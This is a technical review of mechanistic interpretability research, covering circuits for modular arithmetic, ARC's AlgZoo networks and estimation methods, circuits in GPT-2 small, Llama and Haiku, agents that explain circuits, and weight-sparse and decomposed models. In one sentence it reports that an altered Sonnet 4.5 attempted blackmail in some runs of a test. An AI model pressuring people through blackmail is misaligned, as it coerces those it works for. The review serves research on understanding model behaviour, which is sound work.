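Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort shuffles into sets, such as all the shuffles that put a given card in a given place, and argued that the networks find the answer by combining information about which sets the shuffles belong to. Both groups supported their accounts with experiments on the networks' internals.

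Even for modular addition, researchers have reported conflicting results. Transformers used three to eight frequencies, while simpler one-layer MLPs used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews these conflicts and argues that the networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level, in which each cluster of neurons narrows down the answer differently and only the right answer satisfies all of them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many circuits can implement the same algorithm, so part of the dispute is about how much detail an explanation should include.

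*The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) argues that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime looked messy because earlier studies had analyzed them using the wrong kind of frequency. Those studies had found that the networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 51. When the 2026 study ordered the numbers by exponent, the dense pattern became sparse and the neurons fell into clear clusters, as they do for addition.

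Some of the apparent mess in larger models could have the same cause. But mathematicians already knew how to turn multiplication into addition, and nobody has comparable knowledge about most of what a language model computes.

### Compact proofs

Compact proofs can be used to grade competing explanations of a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced them in 2024, using small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some value. Testing every input can always establish this too, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already allow about 16.8 million inputs.

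A good explanation of a network shortens the proof of its accuracy. If a researcher claims that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number in a list and copies it to the output, she can check how attention compares any two numbers and whether the head copies each number correctly, then combine the results instead of running the network on every list. Wherever her explanation is vague, she has to assume the worst case, which lowers the accuracy she can guarantee. The length of the proof measures how much the explanation simplifies the network, and the guaranteed accuracy measures how faithful the explanation is.

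The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was error with no visible structure. A weight matrix may consist of a simple pattern plus something that looks like noise, and a proof must allow for the noise in one matrix combining with the noise in the next in the most damaging way. These allowances compound, so a guarantee could become worthless in a deep network even if the explanation was nearly right.

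Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied compact proofs to the dispute over groups. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation of the networks trained on shuffles. Their own account, which combined elements of both, guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, and verifying this was about three times as fast as brute force. This is progress on a disputed question, but more than half of the networks had no such guarantee, on a task with only 14,400 possible inputs.

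Proofs also revealed that the account of modular addition had not fully explained how neurons that only add and clip can multiply cosines. For pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and that the total area gives the required value.

### AlgZoo's ten-parameter network

ARC's mechanistic estimates ask for less certainty than a proof, since an estimate can assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel out. Even so, ARC has found it hard to produce good ones for very small trained networks. Its AlgZoo collection contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the family it has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. The hidden state h starts at zero, and each new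 number x changes it to:

h′ = ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

After the last number, W_oh · h gives a score for each position, and the network picks the highest. W_hh, W_hi and W_oh are its learned weights. ARC describes three of these networks in detail:

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
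| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller. ARC hand-wrote a version of this network that never makes a mistake. Its input weights are 1 and −1. At each step, each hidden neuron subtracts its own old value and adds the other's. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. The scores are therefore 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first number.

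The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less tidy. Suppose we plot its two inputs as a point on a plane. Rays from the origin divide the plane into six regions, and within each the second position's score minus the first's is a simple linear function:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both coefficients, a₀ and a₁, are positive, but their values change from region to region. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four regions, only one hidden neuron is active at the end, and the relative size of the coefficients shows that the answer is always right. In the other two regions, both neurons are active and the line x₀ = x₁ runs through the region. The network is accurate there only to the extent that a₀ and a₁ are equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

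The error rate follows from the geometry. The network changes its answer along a line with a very slightly different slope from x₀ = x₁, so it is wrong on inputs that fall between the two lines. These inputs form a sliver in each of the two regions, and the slivers together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. Since a full circle is 2π radians, the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate this closely.

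ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions.
- About 22 bits for the two near-matches, at 11 bits each.

These facts leave almost no surprise, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach this accuracy.

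### Why the same method fails on larger networks

ARC explained the smallest network by checking nearly every region. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and each number that a recurrent network reads adds another layer of depth. In the 432-parameter network, 16 neurons can each be on or off at ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of these never occur, but an explanation that needs one bit per region would be too long with only 14,000 regions, because the parameters themselves take up fewer than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each. Checking the regions would also take much more computation than sampling.

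For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It also used what it learned to build by hand a network that is right 99.99 percent of the time. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

The 432-parameter network required a different approach, so the researchers looked for features. They found that neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 holds the previous maximum and neuron 4 records how far the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. As the network reads 3, 1 and 5, their values are (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2), so their sum is always the maximum so far. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls short of the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same for a maximum that leaves out one recent number.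 These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum.

Building on this idea, ARC designed a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 percent of the time, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design. Five of the trained network's neurons had intelligible roles, but these did not yield an adequate estimate of its 95.3 percent accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections. The errors in ARC's approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex, and ARC had not accounted for them.

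### Answers to ARC's challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

Two readers made progress in the comments under ARC's post. One described four neurons in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. This description explained 99.2 percent of the variance in the neurons' activations, but it left most of the network unexamined.

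The other, Martin Keane, found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. When someone asked him to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, he worked out which neurons are active at each step. This reduces the network to linear operations for any given pair of positions. However, his formula includes only the two largest numbers, and he had found that the network makes no mistakes when all other inputs are zero, so the formula seems to leave out whatever causes the errors. The discussion did not produce an estimate that met ARC's challenge.

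ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights without running them. The method starts by treating the activations at each layer as normally distributed, then tracks the most important deviations from that distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could sometimes also estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a comparable number of samples.

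The method is better suited to random networks than to trained ones, because training can make specific and more complicated departures from a normal distribution important. It also works poorly on deep networks. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026), nevertheless conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method, given enough information about how training selected the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play.

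A public contest is now testing whether others can do better. AIcrowd, which runs it with ARC, says that methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard", so the contest uses random networks. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower, partly to give mechanistic methods a better chance. Entries close on October 17, 2026. A win for a mechanistic method would be an advance on wide networks, but it would not show that the problem with depth was solved. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director puts the organization's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 percent.

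### From tiny networks to language models

ARC notes that language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, and infers that fully understanding these small networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models. This is convincing as a claim about methods. A complete explanation of a language model would have to cover a vast number of mechanisms, including whatever it uses to find the second-largest number in a list, and researchers cannot yet fully explain a network that does only that.

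It is less convincing as a claim about difficulty. The 432-parameter network has to fit the task into 16 neurons, while ARC's tidier design uses 22. Keane found that almost every ablation badly hurt the smaller network's accuracy, which suggests it has little room to keep its functions separate. A language model might solve the same task with a cleaner circuit, although superposition could make that circuit share neurons with others.

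The strict standard also matters less when a claim is more modest. Anthropic's evidence that Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step toward answering Austin does not depend on estimating how often Haiku gets capitals right. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains only part of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It identifies internal channels that hold the plan and a mechanism by which competing moves suppress one another. These findings can be correct even if most of the network remains unexplained.

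AlgZoo shows that some encouraging scores guarantee little. In a network small enough to print on one page, a description accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance in four neurons, each with an intelligible role, but did not show how often the network would be right. Such a description would look like a success in most studies of large models.

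## Why explanations of pretrained language models stay partial

Nobody has explained a pretrained language model as fully as ARC explained its ten-parameter network. Researchers instead pick one narrow behavior and try to trace it from prompt to output. The most thorough attempts cover a sentence pattern in GPT-2 small, addition in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

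### Names in GPT-2 small

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the gift. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

To discover this, they worked backward from the output using path patching. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the direct paths to a chosen later component. If the model then did worse, that component depended on that head. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes, three of which do most of the work:

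- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the name movers away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

There is strong evidence that name movers copy the names they attend to. When the researchers calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

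The account barely covers the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads directly affecting the output did not attend to either name, so the explanation may not carry over even to the next larger model.

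### Addition: a helix or a bag of heuristics

Researchers have proposed two explanations of how language models add, and they sound incompatible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, and found circuits that accounted for 96 percent of performance on simple arithmetic. The circuits needed about 200 MLP neurons per layer in the middle and late layers. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many directly promoted answers that fit the pattern. The paper sorted 91 percent of the neurons into such types and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm.

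Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Other types still favored the right answer, which fits the idea that many weak rules add up. But the researchers defined the types themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They modeled the vector for a number a as:

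h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fitted matrix. The number's position on each circle repeats every T steps, while the first term increases steadily, so the shape is a generalized helix. To add 27 and 35 on the circle with period 10, the model would combine turns of 252 and 180 degrees. The total is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which corresponds to a last digit of 2. The circle with period 100 gives the approximate size of the answer, 62. This is the clock method from modular addition, applied to several circles at once.

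In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Swapping in the fitted helix for a number restored the right answer almost as well as swapping in the original activations. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the addition itself, the step that combines two helices into one. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

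The two accounts are probably compatible as descriptions of the neurons. A neuron that responds to part of the circle with period 10 is active for sums with certain last digits, and one that responds to part of the circle with period 100 is active for a range of sums, so a catalog of heuristics would include both.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that form clusters, each of which computes a sum modulo a particular period. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary addition, months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, it computes 14 and then converts that to February. When the researchers transplanted part of its activations from such questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time and never output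 a month. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the transplant still produced the right sum 63 percent of the time, so many of those errors occurred in the conversion to a month.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of computation digit by digit. They identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and replaced one group's activations with those from another problem. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the hundreds group's activations changed only the hundreds digit, as intended, in 68.5 percent of additions. The rates were 51 percent for units and 33 percent for tens. All three rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version.

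Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the models make mistakes and a proper algorithm should work on every input. That argument is weak if the model computes with noisy quantities, because a correct procedure with noisy steps would also make mistakes. *Close enough?* (2026) cites research by Wen and colleagues that found mistakes of this kind in long additions, where errors tended to be off by one because noise pushed a carry signal over a digit boundary.

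### How Haiku decides where to break a line

The strongest case on a production model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines a task that people do by eye. Many emails and source files have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, Haiku has to compute whether the next word will fit, although it receives tokens rather than characters and isn't given the limit.

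In the main example, lines have up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and period, so Haiku starts a new line. When ordinary prose was wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku was also predicting breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

An attribution graph for the example showed features that track the number of characters so far in the line, such as one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The researchers found ten of these features, then averaged the residual stream over all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. The features correspond to different places along this curve.

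A straight line would represent the count less well. Keeping 150 positions far enough apart on a line would require much longer vectors for high counts than for low ones, and the model's rescaling would remove much of that difference. Vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be easy to distinguish.

Several attention heads build the curve together. After a line break, each head attends to the break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. From this it estimates the character count at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer explain 93 percent of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

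**Comparing.** Haiku stores the width of the previous line on a similar curve at the line break. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simplified version with circles, let each character be a turn of 2 degrees, and let the head rotate the count by a further 10 degrees. For a count i and a width k, the attention score is then:

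score = cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The score is highest when five characters remain, regardless of line width. For a width of 50, it is 0.99 at 42 characters and 0.34 at 10. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches.

A single boundary head cannot determine exactly how many characters remain. One head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but other heads have different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases. After finding this head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

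The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

To test the account, the researchers removed the six dimensions that hold the count, which substantially worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Substituting a different count within those dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum", as did changing the estimate of the characters remaining.

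The most convincing test resembles an optical illusion. The researchers noticed that some counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. It is hard to see how anyone would have thought of "@@" without looking inside the model. Inserting it into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction most were mainly symbols used in code. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

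Even so, the explanation covers only part of the decision. It takes "aluminum" as given, and the researchers did not analyze the geometry behind the choice of word. They also did not determine how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word has more than one token.

### What stops a study from going end to end

One obstacle is that a single quantity can be spread over many parts of a model. No single attention head in Haiku holds the character count. In Llama 3 8B, the digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues selected together contained about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer. An explanation that names a few important parts leaves out many small contributions, which can matter when the model needs an exact answer.

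Attention is often unexplained too. The S-inhibition heads give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. Researchers can show the effects of this attention but not why the heads attend to that token. Gurnee and colleagues could explain the boundary heads because line width and character count are numbers, which they could vary and plot. They warn that this approach becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to quantify.

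Errors also accumulate when researchers explain one step after another. In GPT-J, keeping 1 percent of the neurons and replacing the rest with their averages preserved the right answer on 80 percent of addition problems. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values calculated from the helix worked about 75 percent as well as using the real inputs. If the two losses multiply, the simplified model would solve about 60 percent of the problems. Depth makes this worse. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the gap between predicted and actual effects grew across layers.

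All three case studies explain the choice of a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below 100 so that every answer would be one token. An agent that reasons, calls tools and reads the results may produce thousands of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. Runs that start the same way can also end differently. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the altered Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in only a few runs, and a graph of one token could not explain why those runs differed from the rest.

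Interpreting the results also takes a lot of time. In its summary of the Haiku research, Anthropic estimated that understanding one circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, graphs for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. This estimate is probably too high, since neighboring graphs would share many features, but agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens.

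A deep case study takes much longer than reading a graph. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without a graph and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that Haiku did not represent cleanly. The features gave them a starting point, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and only tests on synthetic text made their roles clear. There are also many behaviors to study. Line breaking was one of the top 400 skills that Michaud and colleagues identified in a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters.

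### Agents that trace and label circuits

Researchers began automating this work before they had AI agents to do it. Finding a circuit's parts is easier than working out what they do. *MechRL* describes a program that learned to find circuits for twelve behaviors and could then find them for new behaviors without starting a fresh search each time. *S^3martCirc* (2026) argues that finding the parts and explaining them depend on each other and should be done together.

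The best measurements of how well agents explain circuits come from Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They gave agents 84 circuits with known algorithms in small transformers. For each part of a circuit, the agent observed its activity, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on that part. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried again.

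The best agent at sorting parts into five categories got 79 percent right, while always choosing the most common category would have got 44 percent right. The best agent at identifying a circuit's overall task was right for 83 percent of the circuits. The agents' written descriptions of individual parts did less well, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The circuits are also very simple, averaging about two parts each, and the agents did not have to find them.

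The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its code ran without errors, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models are now available, so these scores may understate what agents can do, particularly in writing code that runs.

Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of its 10 parts, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partially. These results are encouraging, but the agents may have remembered some of the answers, because other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 response that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small from published accounts, though it wrongly credits the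 study to Anthropic. Khan and colleagues left that task out of their benchmark because of this kind of recall.

Automatic labels for features in real dictionaries may also hide what the features do. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated part of the line-breaking analysis on open models and found features that track position in the line, but their automatic labels often didn't describe their role in counting. An agent that relied on the labels would have overlooked the mechanism, as the Anthropic researchers nearly did when they read the features' top examples.

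### Which limits could be lifted

Of these limits, human labor is the most clearly practical. Agents are cheap to run in parallel, and better models should write better tests. Checking the agents' work is harder, because a wrong explanation can sound as plausible as a right one, and real models have no known correct explanation to compare it with. Requiring agents to predict something surprising, as the researchers did with "@@", would help.

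Distributed features and unexplained attention also seem to be practical rather than fundamental limits, since Gurnee and colleagues overcame both for one behavior. Doing so took a great deal of expert work and relied on a quantity that was easy to measure. They describe the result as an existence proof rather than a recipe, and call for methods that find the geometry of such features automatically.

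A model's behavior over a long output is hard to explain partly because it involves thousands of steps. Researchers need a way to summarize those steps without losing the one that mattered, and none of these case studies provides one. The random choice of each token needs no explanation, because researchers know how the model draws from its probabilities.

Error is the limit most likely to be permanent. Some of it comes from imperfect tools, but enlarging OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionaries seemed to reduce error only to a certain level. A different method might explain the remaining error. But if that error consists of a very large number of small adjustments with no common pattern, neither better tools nor more labor would produce an explanation short enough to use.

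The number of behaviors to explain may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because models reuse mechanisms across tasks. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that serve four tasks, which a researcher might otherwise have studied separately. Nobody knows how common such sharing is in frontier models, but more sharing would mean that a full account requires fewer separate studies.

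## Training or decomposing models so that their circuits are simple

The methods described so far look for structure in networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers can also train a network to have simple circuits from the start, and a team at OpenAI published the best-known attempt at this in November 2025. Researchers now at Goodfire have pursued another approach, which rewrites an existing network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces.

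### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every channel of the residual stream (every number in the vector), so even a simple behavior can involve thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while allowing each neuron only a few connections. They found circuits in them as follows:

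1. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.
2. They choose a task in which the model has to pick between two possible next tokens. They wrote 20 of these.
3. They attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, attention channel, and channel that a layer reads or writes. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the pretraining data.
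4. With the model's weights fixed, a second round of training adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target is a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

The nodes that remain on and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit. This circuit applies to every prompt in the task, whereas an attribution graph describes only one prompt.

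### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. One of the sparse models does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second's as its value, which is what it copies.
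- At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

If the opening mark gets an attention score of 8 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0, the head's attention weight on the mark is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or about 0.993. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.99 or −0.99, which is enough to determine the answer.

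This explains both attention and the MLP layer, which the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small did not. The account is still slightly simplified, since it treats the head's query as constant. Fixing the query at a constant on all pretraining text did about 18 percent as much damage as removing the head's output. Some nodes also have other roles elsewhere in the data.

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. In 40 tokens they would average only 0.05, and the model would wrongly close only one. The unpruned model did fail on longer nested lists,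 as did dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) of similar capability. The researchers could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it.

That is good evidence for the averaging mechanism, but the bracket circuit is more complicated than its diagram suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other attention channels and neurons with 1,217 more. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand.

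### Smaller than what?

The team compared sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well, pruning both to the same loss on the same tasks. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, indicating that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same also made its circuits simpler and its predictions better. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size simplified its circuits but worsened its predictions. However, the team had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

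In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares his team's circuits with the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. He calls his team's circuits "orders of magnitude simpler" because they have about half a dozen channels and neurons, while the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit contain 1,664 channels. But Wang and colleagues treated each head as a unit and did not check which of its channels mattered, so 1,664 may greatly overstate the number the task needs. Choosing between two kinds of quotation mark is also easier than copying one of many possible names, and Gao concedes that his team built its models to be interpretable.

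The factor of 16 is the better estimate of what sparse training achieves, because that comparison holds the tasks and pruning method fixed. Gao's circuits also passed a harder ablation test than the GPT-2 circuit did, because the test replaced activations with averages over all the pretraining data, which contain no hints about the task. However, the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### When pruning creates the circuit

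A small circuit may perform a task without being the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks, including a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, and results on the third were mixed. But he also found several signs that pruning had changed how the models worked.

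In one test, the task was to complete a sentence with "is" if it was about a boy and "when" if it was about a girl. No model had any reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. Circuits for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model on sentences with two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 81 percent of such sentences, but many of the pruned circuits used the second rule and failed on them.

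Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. His results also do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, because he replaced ablated activations with zeros, which usually gave him smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. With averages, he needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's necessity test offers some protection, but it cannot show whether the nodes in a circuit do the same jobs after pruning as before.

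A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a cause in the comments. In a large network, the pruning procedure can delete parts that matter but whose effects cancel out, leaving the right answer. He proposed a harder test, in which a search procedure looks for the combination of discarded parts that, when restored, makes the error largest.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models would be more useful if researchers could use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

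Even with accurate conversion, the two models could compute each step differently, so training also uses hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other. The hybrids' output has to match the dense model's. A four-layer model has four attention and four MLP sublayers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to mix the two models, but training uses only those that switch once.

The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model in two experiments. In the first, they found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", where it does not belong,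 but the effect was weaker.

These results are preliminary, as the team says. They show that a bridge can translate a concept, but researchers can often do that more easily by comparing activations on two prompts. The results don't establish that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit. The failure on long lists is better evidence of a shared mechanism, and finding it didn't require a bridge.

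To save compute, the team suggests training bridged models on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would not explain the whole model, and the result would depend on whether the chosen text covered the behavior that mattered.

Jacobian sparse autoencoders are another way to simplify connections without training a new language model. The Jacobian is a table of slopes, each measuring how much one output feature of a layer changes when one input feature changes slightly. Training makes most of these slopes close to zero, so that each output feature depends on few input features. But a slope describes only small changes around one input. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the developers of the sparse transformers, setting weights to zero is the more straightforward way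 to ensure sparse connections.

### Splitting an existing model's weights

Parameter decomposition also starts from a trained model, but it splits up the weights rather than the activations. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them on any given input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, it estimates how much each piece contributed to an output and keeps only the top few active. Every piece was as large as the whole model, so 10,000 pieces of a model with 67 million parameters would contain 670 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the pieces much smaller by splitting each weight matrix W separately:

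W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v, from the incoming activations and writes one direction, u, to the output. For a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix, a piece is described by 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

This version also trains a second network to predict each piece's causal importance g on each token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). To test the predictions, the researchers multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, which leaves essential pieces unchanged but can shrink unnecessary ones by any amount. If the predictions are right, the output should stay the same whichever random numbers are drawn.

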